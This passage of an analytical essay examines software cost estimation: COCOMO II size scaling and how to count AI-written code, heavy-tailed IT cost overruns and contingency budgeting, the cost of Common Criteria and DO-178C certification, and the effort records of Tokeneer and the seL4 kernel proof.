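COCOMO II's exponent comes partly from this kind of data and partly from experts who, like most practitioners, probably expected a diseconomy of scale. Values from about 0.9 to 1.2 seem compatible with the evidence. Across that range, the estimate varies by a factor of two for a project ten times larger than those on record, and by a factor of four for one a hundred times larger. The uncertainty is greater for high-assurance projects because proofs may grow at a different rate from the code. The safest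 approach is to forecast from finished projects of similar size and to give any large extrapolation as a range.

### When an AI writes the lines

All of this assumes that size measures work. According to the manual, the purpose of counting lines is to measure "the amount of intellectual work put into program development", and line counts were a tolerable substitute for that work when people wrote the code. An AI agent can write thousands of lines with very little human effort. It can also write twice as many lines as the program needs, and the formula would count the extra lines as extra work.

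The COCOMO II manual already has rules for code that nobody on the project wrote by hand, because older tools could generate, translate or reuse code. The estimate for AI-written code varies widely depending on which rule is used, as the table shows for 10,000 lines in an otherwise average project.

| How the estimator treats the code | Size entered (KSLOC) | Effort (person-months) |
|---|---|---|
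| New code, every line counted | 10 | 37 |
| Adapted code that people study, partly change and test | 7.2 | 26 |
| Reused code that people test but do not change | 3.8 | 13 |
| Automatic translation, at 2,400 statements per person-month | none | 4 |
| Output of a generator, counting only 200 lines of instructions | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The highest estimate is more than seventy times the lowest. The translation rule is supported by a project that the US standards agency NIST studied. A tool translated 80% of the code automatically, and the project took 35 person-months, compared with COCOMO's estimate of 152. But translation starts from a working program that shows people what the result should do, and an agent writing new software has no such reference.

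For high assurance, the adapted-code rule seems to fit best, because someone has to understand the code well enough to vouch for it. The 7.2 KSLOC in the table assumes that people change 10% of the design and 20% of the code, and that integration and testing take the normal effort. The rule weights these at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives 40%. A penalty for code that nobody on the team has seen before raises this to 64%, and assessing the code adds 8 points, for a total of 72%. If integration and testing took twice the normal effort, the total would be 108%, and the AI-written code would count as slightly more work than ordinary hand-written code.

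Function points partly avoid the problem because they do not depend on how many lines the software takes. COCOMO II accepts them but converts them into lines using typical ratios for each language, such as 128 lines of C or 53 lines of Java per function point. Those ratios come from human-written code. If a proof checker verifies the program, people mainly have to read the formal specification, and its length may measure their work better than the program's length does.

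Another approach is to leave size alone and add a cost driver for AI tools. COCOMO II already has a multiplier for software tools, which ranges from 1.17 for basic editing and debugging tools to 0.78 for strong, well-integrated ones, so better tools can reduce estimated effort by at most a third. Since 2024, Ray Madachy, who worked on COCOMO II, and others have proposed new drivers for AI tools, which would fit naturally into COCOMO III, a successor model in development.

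The size of such a driver depends on which work the AI takes over. In the manual's breakdown of a typical project, implementation accounts for 27% of the effort, and the rest goes to requirements, design, testing, management and similar work. An AI that did all the implementation and nothing else would reduce the effort by 27%. AI agents now do some design and testing too, so the saving on ordinary software could be much larger. High-assurance projects spend a larger share of their effort on checking, so the saving there will be smaller if people still have to do it.

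An AI multiplier also leaves out the cost of the agent's tokens, which may grow with size in its own way.

Calibrating the driver will be difficult. The 161 projects behind COCOMO II all predate AI agents. Because few finished agent-built projects are on record, the Bayesian method would give most of the weight to expert judgment, and the experts would be estimating the effect of tools that change substantially within a year.

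## Cost overruns in thousands of IT projects

Kemerer tested COCOMO and competing models with hindsight, but a funder must rely on the budget set at approval. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared such budgets with final costs, whether the budget came from a formula, an expert or a negotiation. The average overrun in most of these records is moderate, and most of the risk comes from a small share of projects that cost several times their budget.

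### Survey averages and the CHAOS figure

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, compares ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. Between 60% and 80% of projects went over budget or schedule. The average overrun of 30–40% that Jørgensen cited in 2007 also comes from this review. None of the surveys drew a random sample, and several had response rates below 30%. Managers mostly reported on their own projects, which gave them a reason to understate the overruns.

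For years the best-known figure was much higher. In 1994 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, published its CHAOS report, which put the average overrun at 189%. *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, points out that Standish described this figure both as an overrun of 189% and as a cost of 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of 89%. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated it from Standish's own breakdown and got about 89%. Even the lower figure left out the 16% of projects that Standish classed as successful, and they found no sign that Standish had counted projects finishing under budget. Standish had also asked executives to share "failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked about the method, the firm replied that explaining it would be like giving away its business.

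Standish's later surveys gave average overruns of 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002. Software managers are unlikely to have improved that fast, so the later samples probably contained fewer disasters. The 1994 figure did some harm by making bad projects look normal. One project report excused an overrun of 146% as below the industry average. As late as 2008, Boehm and Valerdi used newer CHAOS surveys to argue that estimation is important.

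### A few projects account for most of the overrun

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) covers 1,471 IT projects with an average cost of $167 million. Public agencies ran 92% of them, and 83% were in the United States. The mean overrun was 27%, close to the survey figures, but one in six projects overran by an average of 200%. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the mean, so the other five-sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average.

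A bell curve describes such data poorly. *Double Whammy* (2013) reports almost the same mean, with a standard deviation of 82%. On a bell curve with those values, about 6% of projects would have a negative cost.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) has the largest collection so far, with 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest came from 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached. Each project's estimate comes from its final business case, which usually gave the most likely cost and allowed at most 15% for contingencies.

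Most of these projects were small, with a median budget of $0.7 million. The 2022 collection cannot simply be the 2011 collection with more projects added, because its projects cost $56.5 billion in total, while the 1,471 earlier projects cost about $246 billion.

The researchers had overrun figures for 4,677 projects. The median project finished on budget, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, an overrun of 80%. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) report in *Author's clarification* that 1,870 projects (40%) cost more than their estimate and 495 (11%) cost more than twice their estimate. A single project cost $8.7 billion, or 15% of all the money in the sample. The largest relative overrun was on a workflow customisation job estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

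The true record is probably worse, because the sample leaves out cancelled projects, and firms that track their costs and agree to share them are likely to be better run than most. In the Standish CHAOS surveys that Boehm and Valerdi cite, between 15% and 23% of projects were cancelled. Those figures are somewhat suspect, but even half that share would be a large omission.

The oldest survey in Moløkken and Jørgensen's review, which covered 72 American projects, already showed the skew. They report a median overrun of 34%, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues report a mean of 67% and a maximum of about 525% for the same survey.

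### Lognormal and power-law tails

Whether a budget can allow for extreme overruns depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Two families of curves are the usual candidates for describing this decline.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the cost ratio follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2). At σ = 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median and the 80th percentile is 2.3 times the median. About 24% of projects have a cost ratio more than twice the median, 8% more than four times, 1.9% more than eight times and 0.3% more than sixteen times. The share falls by a larger factor with each doubling, so extreme overruns are very rare under this distribution.

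In a power law, each doubling removes the same proportion. The chance that a project in the tail exceeds a cost ratio *x* is:

(x₀ ÷ x)^a

Here x₀ is the ratio at which the tail begins, and *a* is the tail exponent, with a smaller exponent meaning a heavier tail. If *a* is 1, half as many projects exceed 20 times their estimate as exceed 10 times, and a quarter as many exceed 40 times.

An exponent of 1 also means that the distribution has no finite mean. Each doubling of the cost halves the number of projects that reach it, so projects costing 2 to 4 times their estimate add as much to the average as those costing 4 to 8 times, or 8 to 16 times, and so on without end. In practice, the average of a sample tends to rise as more projects finish, because the larger sample includes rarer and costlier cases. If the exponent is below 1, each band adds more than the one before. If the exponent *a*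 is above 1, each band adds less, and the mean of the tail is *a* × x₀ ÷ (*a* − 1).

Todd Little's 2006 study of 106 software projects at one company supported the lognormal. On average, projects took about twice as long as estimated, and the worst took nearly eight times as long. A lognormal with σ of about 0.6 roughly reproduces both figures. Estimation errors were about as widely spread late in a project as at the start, which contradicts the common belief that estimates become steadily more reliable as work advances.

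Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate and found a tail exponent of 1.3. (They report 2.3, the exponent of the density, which is always larger by 1.) The table compares the ratio of actual to estimated cost under this fit and under a lognormal with σ = 1 and a median project exactly on budget.

| | Lognormal, σ = 1 | IT projects, with the fitted power-law tail |
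|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90th percentile | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 95th percentile | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 99th percentile | 10 | 12 |
| 99.9th percentile | 22 | 72 |
| Mean | 1.65 | 1.8 (observed) |

The lognormal gives larger overruns than the power law for 95 projects out of 100. The power law gives larger overruns only for the worst one or two in 100, but those are enough to give it the higher mean.

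### How firm the power law is

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested whether the real tail differed from a power law by more than chance would explain. They found no such difference on two versions of the test (p = 0.18 and 0.27), while the same tests rejected the lognormal (p = 0.02 and 0.03). A direct comparison on all the projects that overran also favoured the power law. The tail was similar for small, medium and large budgets, which is evidence against the idea that a few careless small projects produced it. Earlier surveys had disagreed about the effect of project size. A Dutch survey found overruns above 10% in 55% of very large projects and 28% of all projects, while the American one found no difference.

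This is good evidence of a heavy tail, but weaker evidence that the tail is a power law. The researchers separately tested the power law from twice the estimate upwards and the lognormal only from about ten times, where the sample had roughly 100 projects. A lognormal with a large σ is hard to tell from a power law over such a range. When the researchers refitted the lognormal to resampled data, its average parameters gave a curve that falls off like a power law with an exponent of 1.2 at ten times the estimate and 1.4 at a hundred times, on either side of the fitted power law's 1.3.

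Schedules had a lighter tail than costs, with an exponent of 2.3 across 962 projects. Little's lognormal distribution for schedules and the power law for costs may therefore both be reasonable descriptions.

The cost exponent also depends on where the tail begins. With a starting point anywhere from about 7 to 19 times the estimate, it falls below 1, and the mean is infinite. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by the same group, compared IT with 22 other kinds of project and found that only IT had an exponent of 1 or less. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* gives that exponent as 0.92, based on 5,360 IT projects, and reports that only 41% of them went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects. But 18% of the IT projects overran by more than half, and their average overrun of 453% adds about 82 percentage points to the mean overrun for all IT projects.

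The fitted curve has an infinite mean, but no real project can have an infinite expected cost, because at some point the sponsor cancels it or runs out of money. Even so, an average taken from past IT projects is unstable, and a project's average cost depends a lot on when its sponsor would give up.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that the tail comes from dependence between components. They simulated a system of 300 components, each costing one unit, and made one randomly chosen component overrun by up to 280 units. Every component that depended on it then overran by the same amount, and so on down the chain. If the first component has no dependents, the project costs at most 1.9 times its budget. If it is the one with 75 direct dependents, the project can cost about 72 times its budget. The simulated costs had a heavy tail, but the researchers took the limit of 280 from their own data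 and assumed that overruns pass on in full, so the simulation shows only that dependence could produce such a tail. The idea is still worth taking seriously for formal verification, where changing one definition can break every proof step that relies on it.

### Contingency for one project and for many

Suppose a funder approves 100 independent projects at $1 million each, and their costs follow the lognormal in the table. The expected total is $165 million, with a standard deviation of about $22 million. If the funder budgets every project at its 80th percentile, the total is $232 million, about 40% more than expected. Keeping the contingency in a central reserve would be cheaper, because a total of about $185 million would be enough roughly 80% of the time.

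Only 18% of the recorded IT projects overran by more than half, so the 80th percentile of cost is below 1.5 times the estimate, but the mean is about 1.8 times. If a funder gives 100 projects, each estimated at $1 million, a 50% contingency, at least four out of five will have enough money. The expected total shortfall is still about $30 million, even if every project returns the money it does not spend. An 80th-percentile budget is sensible protection for the manager of one project, but it can be too low for a funder who pays for all the overruns.

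Pooling projects also helps less when the tail is heavy. Halving the uncertainty in the average cost takes four times as many projects if costs are lognormal, but about twenty times as many if they follow a power law with an exponent of 1.3. With an exponent of 1 or less, pooling does not help at all.

A spending limit does more to reduce the average overrun. Under the fitted curve, projects that cost more than twice their estimate cost 8.7 times the estimate on average. That average is very uncertain. It would be 6 with an exponent of 1.5 and 22 with an exponent of 1.1, and resampling the data puts both exponents within about one standard deviation of the fitted value. If the sponsor stops every project at five times its estimate, the average falls to 3.6, but about 30% of these projects reach the limit and may leave the sponsor with nothing usable. An AI agent's token budget makes such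 a limit easy to enforce, but the sponsor may still pay for work that is never finished.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest that a firm planning a large IT project ask whether it could survive if its biggest project went 400% over budget and delivered only a quarter to a half of its expected benefits. They suggest it also ask whether it could survive if 15% of its medium-sized projects went 200% over budget. They also advise splitting large projects into smaller ones, which should help most when the parts do not depend on each other.

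### Formulas against experts

Replacing optimistic people with a formula might not reduce overruns. In medicine and psychology, simple statistical formulas usually predict as well as experts or better, a pattern that the psychologist Paul Meehl documented in 1954, but the evidence from software is less favorable to formulas. In a 2007 review of software estimation, Jørgensen found sixteen studies that compared the two and reported that experts were more accurate on average in ten of them. This is weak evidence that experts are better, since they would come out ahead in ten or more of the sixteen about 23% of the time if the two were equally good. But it is hard to reconcile with a large advantage for formulas.

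Experts tended to do better when nobody had calibrated the formula to the organisation, or when they knew something the formula left out, such as that a developer had just solved a very similar problem. The relation between size and effort is also less stable than the biology behind a medical prediction, because tools and methods change. Four of the studies combined expert estimates with formulas, and the combinations were about as accurate as the best single method.

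Jørgensen (2014), in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, warns that experts who learn the client's budget tend to move their estimates towards it, and that researchers have found no reliable remedy. Competitive bidding makes this worse, because the winner is often the supplier who underestimated the most. He finds no similar tendency to underestimate in less price-competitive work, such as in-house development. Experts are also overconfident. When they give a range with 90% confidence, the actual effort falls inside it only 60% to 70% of the time. Jørgensen recommends basing the range on the errors in past estimates.

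### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting applies the same idea to whole budgets. It draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a task tend to reason from its details and neglect how similar tasks turned out. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, divides each one's actual cost by its estimate, and uses the spread of these ratios to adjust the new estimate.

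Suppose ten past projects had ratios of actual to estimated cost of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0, and a new project is estimated at $10 million. The median ratio is 1.05, so a budget of $10.5 million has about an even chance of being enough. Eight of the ten ratios are 1.6 or lower, so a budget of $16 million has about an 80% chance. The mean ratio is 1.7, so a funder of many such projects should expect to pay an average of $17 million for each. Without the worst project, the mean would be 1.2.

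The method needs an initial estimate to adjust, but it doesn't require anyone to know why the earlier projects overran. By 2011, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, it was compulsory for large public projects in Britain and Denmark, though that is weak evidence that budgets became more accurate. Jørgensen says it improves software estimates when similar finished projects are available, but that many companies don't use historical data when they estimate. A larger budget can also raise costs because, he notes, work tends to expand to fill the time available.

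Because IT cost overruns have a heavy tail, a small reference class is of limited use to a forecaster. If 1.3% of IT projects cost more than ten times their estimate, as the fitted curve implies, a class of thirty projects has about a two-thirds chance of containing none of them. A forecaster using the class can estimate the 80th percentile reasonably well and still badly underestimate the mean.

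Even thirty similar projects are hard to find for high assurance. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, 2025) describes a Swedish official who had to set aside money for nuclear decommissioning, which had almost no track record. The official proposed using overruns on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor, starting payments at that level, and adjusting them as actual costs became known.

A funder of high-assurance software could use the IT record in a similar way, but it is less clear that IT overruns would be a floor. Unclear goals are one of the usual explanations for those overruns, and fixing requirements in a formal specification removes some of that uncertainty before the main work begins. However, a high-assurance project cannot save money by delivering less evidence. The goals of assurance for a trained AI model are themselves unclear, so treating IT overruns as a floor seems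 safer there.

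## What certification at high assurance levels costs

Certification seems the natural reference class for high assurance because a certification standard specifies in advance what evidence a developer must produce and sorts it into grades. Several cost models estimate the cost of the ordinary software and then add a cost for the grade. Few project records support their figures, and the top grades have the fewest.

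### Seven levels for security, five for aircraft

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The developer writes down claims about what the product does, and an independent evaluator checks them at one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The level measures how thoroughly the evaluator checks, so a product with modest claims can still pass at a high level.

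The seL4 project, which maintains an operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof, sets out the design evidence for each level:

| Level | Description of the security interfaces | Description of the design | Link to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic | None | None |
| EAL2 | Security-enforcing parts | Basic | None |
| EAL3 | Complete summary | Architecture | None |
| EAL4 | Complete | Each module | Code supplied |
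| EAL5 | Complete, semi-formal | Each module, semi-formal | Code supplied |
| EAL6 | Complete, semi-formal | Complete, semi-formal | Design mapped to all the code |
| EAL7 | Complete, formal | Complete, formal | Design mapped to all the code |

A semi-formal description uses a notation with fixed rules, such as a state diagram, while a formal one is written in mathematics. From EAL6 up, the developer must also write a formal model of the security policy. Even at EAL7, the mapping from design to code can be informal, so no level requires a proof about the code itself.

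Testing also becomes more demanding. *Costing the Development of Secure Systems* (Boehm, Colbert and colleagues, 2004) turns the Common Criteria into ratings for a cost model. At the lowest rating, developers test their own product from the outside. Higher ratings add independent testing of every function, then an independent search for vulnerabilities, then a search for covert channels, which are unintended paths that could leak information.

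Aviation authorities accept a different standard, DO-178C, for the software on aircraft. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, about 25 at D and none at E. The largest increase in objectives is from D to C, where developers must also verify the detailed design and the code, in addition to the behaviour.

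The number of objectives understates the step from level B to level A, which adds only two objectives but requires much stricter testing. Suppose a valve opens if pressure and temperature are both high, or if the pilot overrides the controls. At level C, tests must execute every statement, which one test could do here. At level B, they must make the whole condition come out both true and false, which takes two tests. At level A, they must show that each of the three inputs can change the result on its own, which takes at least four. Level A also requires independent people to do more of the checking.

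### What the models charge for assurance

COCOMO II's effort multiplier for required reliability runs from 0.82, when a failure would be a slight inconvenience, to 1.26, when a failure could endanger human life. Like the model's other multipliers, it comes from the USC Center for Software Engineering's 2000 calibration, which combined project data with expert judgement. The scale has no rating above "risk to human life", so a medical device with ordinary testing and a kernel with a formal proof would get the same 26% increase in estimated effort over the nominal rating.

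Other models have much higher multipliers. The cost-metrics manual for US defence analysts in *Software Intensive Systems Data Quality and Estimation Research* (Boehm, 2012) has a short section on "ultrahigh" assurance with three older estimates that range from 3.43 to 8. A slide in *Costs of Secure Software Development* (Boehm and Venson, 2020) lists several newer models and the evidence behind them. The table combines the two lists and gives each model's highest multiplier.

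| Model | Highest multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II, required reliability | 1.26 | 161 projects and expert judgement |
| Reifer's security extension to COCOMO II | 1.75 | Expert opinion |
| Weapon systems model | 1.87 | Expert opinion and 73 data points |
| SoftCost-R | 3.43 | No data cited |
| SEER | 3.47 | No data cited |
| Secure operating system model | 3.75 | Expert opinion, tried on a case study |
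| Bisignani and Reed's 1988 estimate | 8 | No data cited |
| COSECMO, EAL7 | 8.8 to 32 | Expert opinion and two inputs from a company |

The two models with substantial project data have two of the three lowest maximum multipliers. That is weak evidence that experts exaggerate, since the top ratings in those two models probably demand less than EAL7. But every multiplier above 2 rests mostly on expert opinion. Boehm and Venson concluded in 2020 that nobody had properly validated any of the security models with industry data.

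COSECMO, an experimental extension of COCOMO II, is the only model here with a separate effort estimate for each Common Criteria level from EAL3 up. Each level adds 2.5 times as much effort as the level below. The last column shows the lower end of each range applied to a product of 5,000 lines, for which the COCOMO II estimate is 17 person-months if every rating is nominal.

| Level | Added effort | Multiplier | Person-months for 5,000 lines |
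|---|---|---|---|
| EAL3 | 20% to 80% | 1.2 to 1.8 | 21 |
| EAL4 | 50% to 200% | 1.5 to 3 | 26 |
| EAL5 | 125% to 500% | 2.3 to 6 | 39 |
| EAL6 | 313% to 1,250% | 4.1 to 13.5 | 71 |
| EAL7 | 781% to 3,125% | 8.8 to 32 | 152 |

The table depends on the factor of 2.5, and any error in that factor compounds with each level. With the same 20% at EAL3, a factor of 2 would give a multiplier of 4.2 at EAL7, and a factor of 3 would give 17. The evidence for the factor consists of experts' views and quoted certification prices, and only two of the inputs came from a company.

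Expert estimates of the effort high assurance requires vary widely. Boehm and Venson (2020), in *Secure Software Development Levels and Costs*, surveyed security practitioners in two rounds, with 17 participants and then 14. They asked how much more effort the most rigorous security practices would take than the least rigorous. Multiplying the median answers for design, coding and verification gives a factor of 3.7, but multiplying the means gives 10.3. Answers varied most on verification, which is the largest part of the work in high assurance. The participants also expected the strictest level to make the program larger, by 68% at the median, because security functions such as audit logs and encryption need extra code. Applying COCOMO II's nominal exponent to this increase and multiplying by 3.7 gives about 6.5 times the effort.

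### Paying for assurance only where it matters

A high multiplier raises the total much less if it applies to only a small part of the system. Boehm and colleagues recommend estimating trusted software, the part that enforces security, separately from the rest. Their example has 10,000 trusted lines in an application with a million other lines. It uses a scale exponent of 1 and made-up multipliers from 1 to 7.

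The estimate is 3,146 person-months if the top multiplier applies only to the trusted part, which is 6% more than with no security requirements, and 20,786 if it applies to the whole system. The saving is real only if no fault in the other million lines can defeat the trusted part, so the team has to design for that separation and then show that it holds. This architectural decision may change the cost more than the choice between EAL5 and EAL6.

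### What evaluations have cost

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes, reviewed the country's Common Criteria evaluations in *Information Assurance* (2006). A vendor negotiated a price with one of ten accredited commercial laboratories, and the government then checked the laboratory's work. Programme officials put the price of testing at $100,000 to $170,000 for EAL2 and $300,000 to $750,000 for EAL4. Based on the midpoints, the price roughly doubled with each level, which is close to COSECMO's factor of 2.5. But these are testing fees, while COSECMO estimates added development effort.

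The fee doesn't include the vendor's own work. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors took about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. One laboratory found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated.

Testing took four to six months at EAL2 and one to two years at EAL4. Daniel Kent, a director at the network equipment company Cisco, says in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) that certification commonly took 10 to 18 months and should ideally take no more than six. According to *Information Assurance*, vendors tended to underestimate the time. Vendors and laboratories disagreed about how long it took partly because vendors counted from the decision to seek a certificate and laboratories counted from the signing of the contract.

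The cost also recurs, because each new version of a product needs a fresh evaluation or a review of the changes. Ten of 18 federal agencies complained that the certified products were not the current versions. GAO could not determine how much the evaluations improved security. They led to two or three fixes on average, but nobody had collected the laboratories' findings, partly because of non-disclosure agreements.

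These figures are twenty years old and go no higher than EAL4, the level where high assurance begins. GAO notes that above EAL4 the National Security Agency (NSA) had to test the more demanding parts itself, so there was no commercial price to record.

### The $1,000-per-line rule

The best-known figure for the higher levels is a rule of thumb that software certified at EAL6 costs $1,000 per line. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the seL4 kernel, calls it an industry rule and applies it to the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, which gives $8.7 million. The group cites no source for the rule, which does not specify what year's dollars it uses or whether the price covers writing the software or only certifying it. It should be given about as much weight as an experienced engineer's guess.

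COCOMO II estimates 32 person-months for 8,700 lines at nominal ratings, and COSECMO's lowest multiplier for EAL6 raises that to 131. At an assumed $15,000 per person-month, used for all the conversions below, that is $2 million. Rating the kernel as extremely complex raises it to $3.4 million. The rule of thumb is still 2.5 times higher, but there is too little evidence for either figure to use one to correct the other.

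### A flight-control system at level A

Cost records for avionics are scarce because companies keep them secret. One exception is a flight-control system that a Brazilian company developed between 2013 and 2017 and certified at level A. At the start, its engineers used COCOMO II without calibrating it. They guessed that the software would have 140,000 lines of code, gave reliability and documentation the top ratings, and got an estimate of 1,257 person-months.

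The finished system had 170,000 lines and took 1,780 person-months, so the estimate was 29% below the actual effort. If the engineers had known the final size, the formula would have given 1,559 person-months, so more than half of the shortfall came from underestimating the size. The reliability and documentation multipliers together raised the estimate by only 55%, yet the corrected figure is only about 12% below the actual effort. This is some evidence against multipliers of 3 or more for level A, though the team's other ratings could have hidden a larger effect. It is also unclear whether the recorded hours include those of a US supplier whose software the estimate covered.

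The schedule estimate was much worse. The project took 54 months instead of 31. Staffing peaked at 55 people during verification, which accounts for 43 of the 71 objectives.

DO-178C also limits how much a developer could save by having an AI agent write level A code. A tool whose unverified output goes into the aircraft must pass a strict qualification under a companion standard, DO-330, which looks very hard for a language model. The requirements are lighter for a tool that only checks software, so the cheaper route is probably to let an agent write the code and have a qualified checker verify it. The seL4 project knows of nobody who has qualified the proof assistant Isabelle as such a checker, but thinks Isabelle should pass.

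### Tokeneer

The best evidence that high assurance can be cheap comes from an experiment the NSA commissioned in the early 2000s. The agency hired Praxis, a British company that specialised in critical software, to find out whether a developer could meet the requirements of EAL5 at an acceptable cost. Praxis rebuilt part of Tokeneer, an NSA research system that uses smart cards and fingerprints to control entry to a secure room.

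The team wrote a formal specification in Z, a mathematical notation, then wrote the core program in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. SPARK's tools can prove that a program is free of certain run-time errors, such as division by zero. The core had 9,939 lines and took about 260 person-days, which is 38 lines per person-day over the whole project. During coding alone, the team wrote about 200 lines per person-day, so coding took about a fifth of the effort.

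Praxis took about 14 person-months, far less than the models predict. COCOMO II estimates 37 person-months for a program of this size with no special assurance, and COSECMO's lowest multiplier for EAL5 raises that to 83.

The code also had few serious defects. The NSA published the whole project in 2008, and analysts later checked the code using automatic tools and manual reviews. They found about ten defects that could make the system fail. Only two were in the SPARK core, and the rest were in a much smaller amount of supporting software that Praxis had written in ordinary Ada.

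Some of the gap between forecast and outcome comes from the people. Praxis used a few specialists who already knew the method, and top ratings for analysts and programmers would roughly halve COCOMO II's estimate. The team was also rebuilding a system whose purpose was already clear, for a customer who wanted the experiment to work. Tokeneer was a demonstration, so its cost does not include a full Common Criteria evaluation. Even so, these advantages would have to account for a factor of six to explain the whole gap. Precise specification probably also saved some of the rework that ordinary projects do later. Hall and Chapman of Praxis had made the same claim about an earlier secure system in a 2002 article, cited by Boehm and colleagues, that reported lower overall costs.

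### A multiplier or a steeper curve

Most of the models treat assurance as a multiplier, so the percentage premium stays the same for a product ten times larger. But an EAL4 evaluation costing $300,000 to $750,000 adds $30 to $75 per line to a product of 10,000 lines and less than a dollar per line to a product of a million. GAO found that the fee depended on the level, the laboratory, the scope of the claims and the number of modules containing the security functions. At the lower levels, then, a large part of the premium is closer to a fixed charge than to a multiplier.

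In COSECMO, assurance effort at the higher levels grows faster than the size of the system. Boehm gives the multipliers for a 5,000-line system as 1.50 at EAL4 and 8.8 at EAL7. These are the bottom of each range, so the higher values must apply to larger systems. If the top of each range applies at a million lines, EAL4 raises the scale exponent from COCOMO II's nominal 1.10 to about 1.23, and EAL7 raises it to about 1.34. Faster growth is plausible because from EAL6 the developer has to account for all of the code, and the number of possible interactions can grow faster than the number of lines. But the growth in COSECMO comes from expert opinion, and no set of finished projects confirms it.

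The available records cannot settle the question, as a comparison shows:

| Case | Lines | Person-months | Lines per person-day | Cost per line at $15,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeneer core, built to EAL5 | 9,939 | 14 | 38 | $21 |
| Flight-control system, level A | 170,000 | 1,780 | 5 | $157 |
| The EAL6 rule, applied to seL4 | 8,700 | 580 (implied) | 0.8 | $1,000 |

A line through the first two cases has an exponent of 1.7, a severe diseconomy of scale, but the projects also differ in standard, method, staff and purpose, and the aircraft software had to be certified. The third case is almost the same size as the first but costs nearly fifty times as much per line, so size clearly isn't the main reason for that difference.

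A single multiplier is therefore defensible only for products close in size to those used to derive it, and there are hardly any such products on record at the higher levels. For a small trusted component, a forecaster would do better to add up a fixed cost for documents and evaluation, the cost of development at the effort per line of a similar finished project, and a yearly cost for re-evaluating new versions. For a large system at EAL6 or EAL7, the exponent is an assumption, and a forecast should include the results for both 1.10 and 1.34. Starting from the same cost at 5,000 lines, the two exponents give costs that differ by a factor of two at 100,000 lines.

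## The proof of the seL4 kernel

The seL4 kernel, to which its makers applied the $1,000-per-line rule, also has a detailed cost record. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can compromise the whole system. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as possible, with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales designed it, wrote it and proved in Isabelle that the C code does only what a formal specification allows.

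The team finished that proof in July 2009. It covers 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code, leaving out the start-up code, and assumes that the compiler, assembly code and hardware are correct. Even so, it goes further than EAL7 requires.

### The ledger

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) is the fullest published account of the effort. Most of the line counts below come from an earlier article, *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues).

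| Work | Person-years | Lines produced |
|---|---|---|
| Design and prototype in Haskell | 2.0 | 5,700 of Haskell |
| C code | 0.2 | 8,700 of C |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 | 4,900 written by hand, 13,000 translated from the Haskell |
| Proof that the Haskell design meets the specification | 8 | 110,000 of proof |
| Proof that the C matches the Haskell design | 3 | 55,000 of proof |
| Tools, frameworks and libraries | 9 | about 35,000, including generated proofs |
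| Total | 22.7 | |

The Haskell prototype is a layer between the specification and the C code. The specification describes what the kernel does but leaves some choices open. For scheduling, it requires only that the kernel pick a thread that is ready to run. The Haskell layer adds the rule that threads take turns in order of priority, and the C code implements this rule with pointers and tightly packed data.

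Most of the difficulty was in proving the Haskell design correct, and 80% of the effort on that proof went into invariants. An invariant is a property that must hold at all times, for example that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. The team proved about 80 of them for the design. Each one took a lot of work because the team had to check that no function in the kernel could break it.

The familiar figure of 200,000 lines of Isabelle includes libraries and tool-generated proofs. The two main proofs contain about 165,000 handwritten lines.

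The figure of 22.7 person-years is less exact than it looks. The team counted hours rigorously only for some later work, and Klein and colleagues describe the older entries as rough, conservative estimates. Rigorous counting showed that the security proofs had taken less effort than the team had previously reported.

For comparison, the team used SLOCCount, a line-counting tool that applies a basic version of COCOMO. In embedded mode, it estimates 3.6 × 8.7^1.20, or 48 person-months, for a kernel of this size with no special assurance. The actual design and coding took about 26. The project's total effort was about ten times that, or six times without the general-purpose tools. COCOMO II's top reliability rating adds only 26%, which is far too little. COSECMO's multiplier for EAL7 starts at 8.8, which is about right with the tools included but too high without them.

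By 2014 the team had spent a further 8.5 person-years on other proofs. Showing that the compiled machine code matches the C took 2 of these and removed the need to trust the compiler. Proofs of security properties took another 4.1. The proof of integrity, which means that no program can change data without authority, took only 7.4 person-months because the team could reason about the short specification and carry the result down to the code. The team estimated that a proof directly about the C would have taken ten times as long. The proof of confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of which went into removing open choices from the specification and repairing the existing proofs.

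### Why the published totals differ

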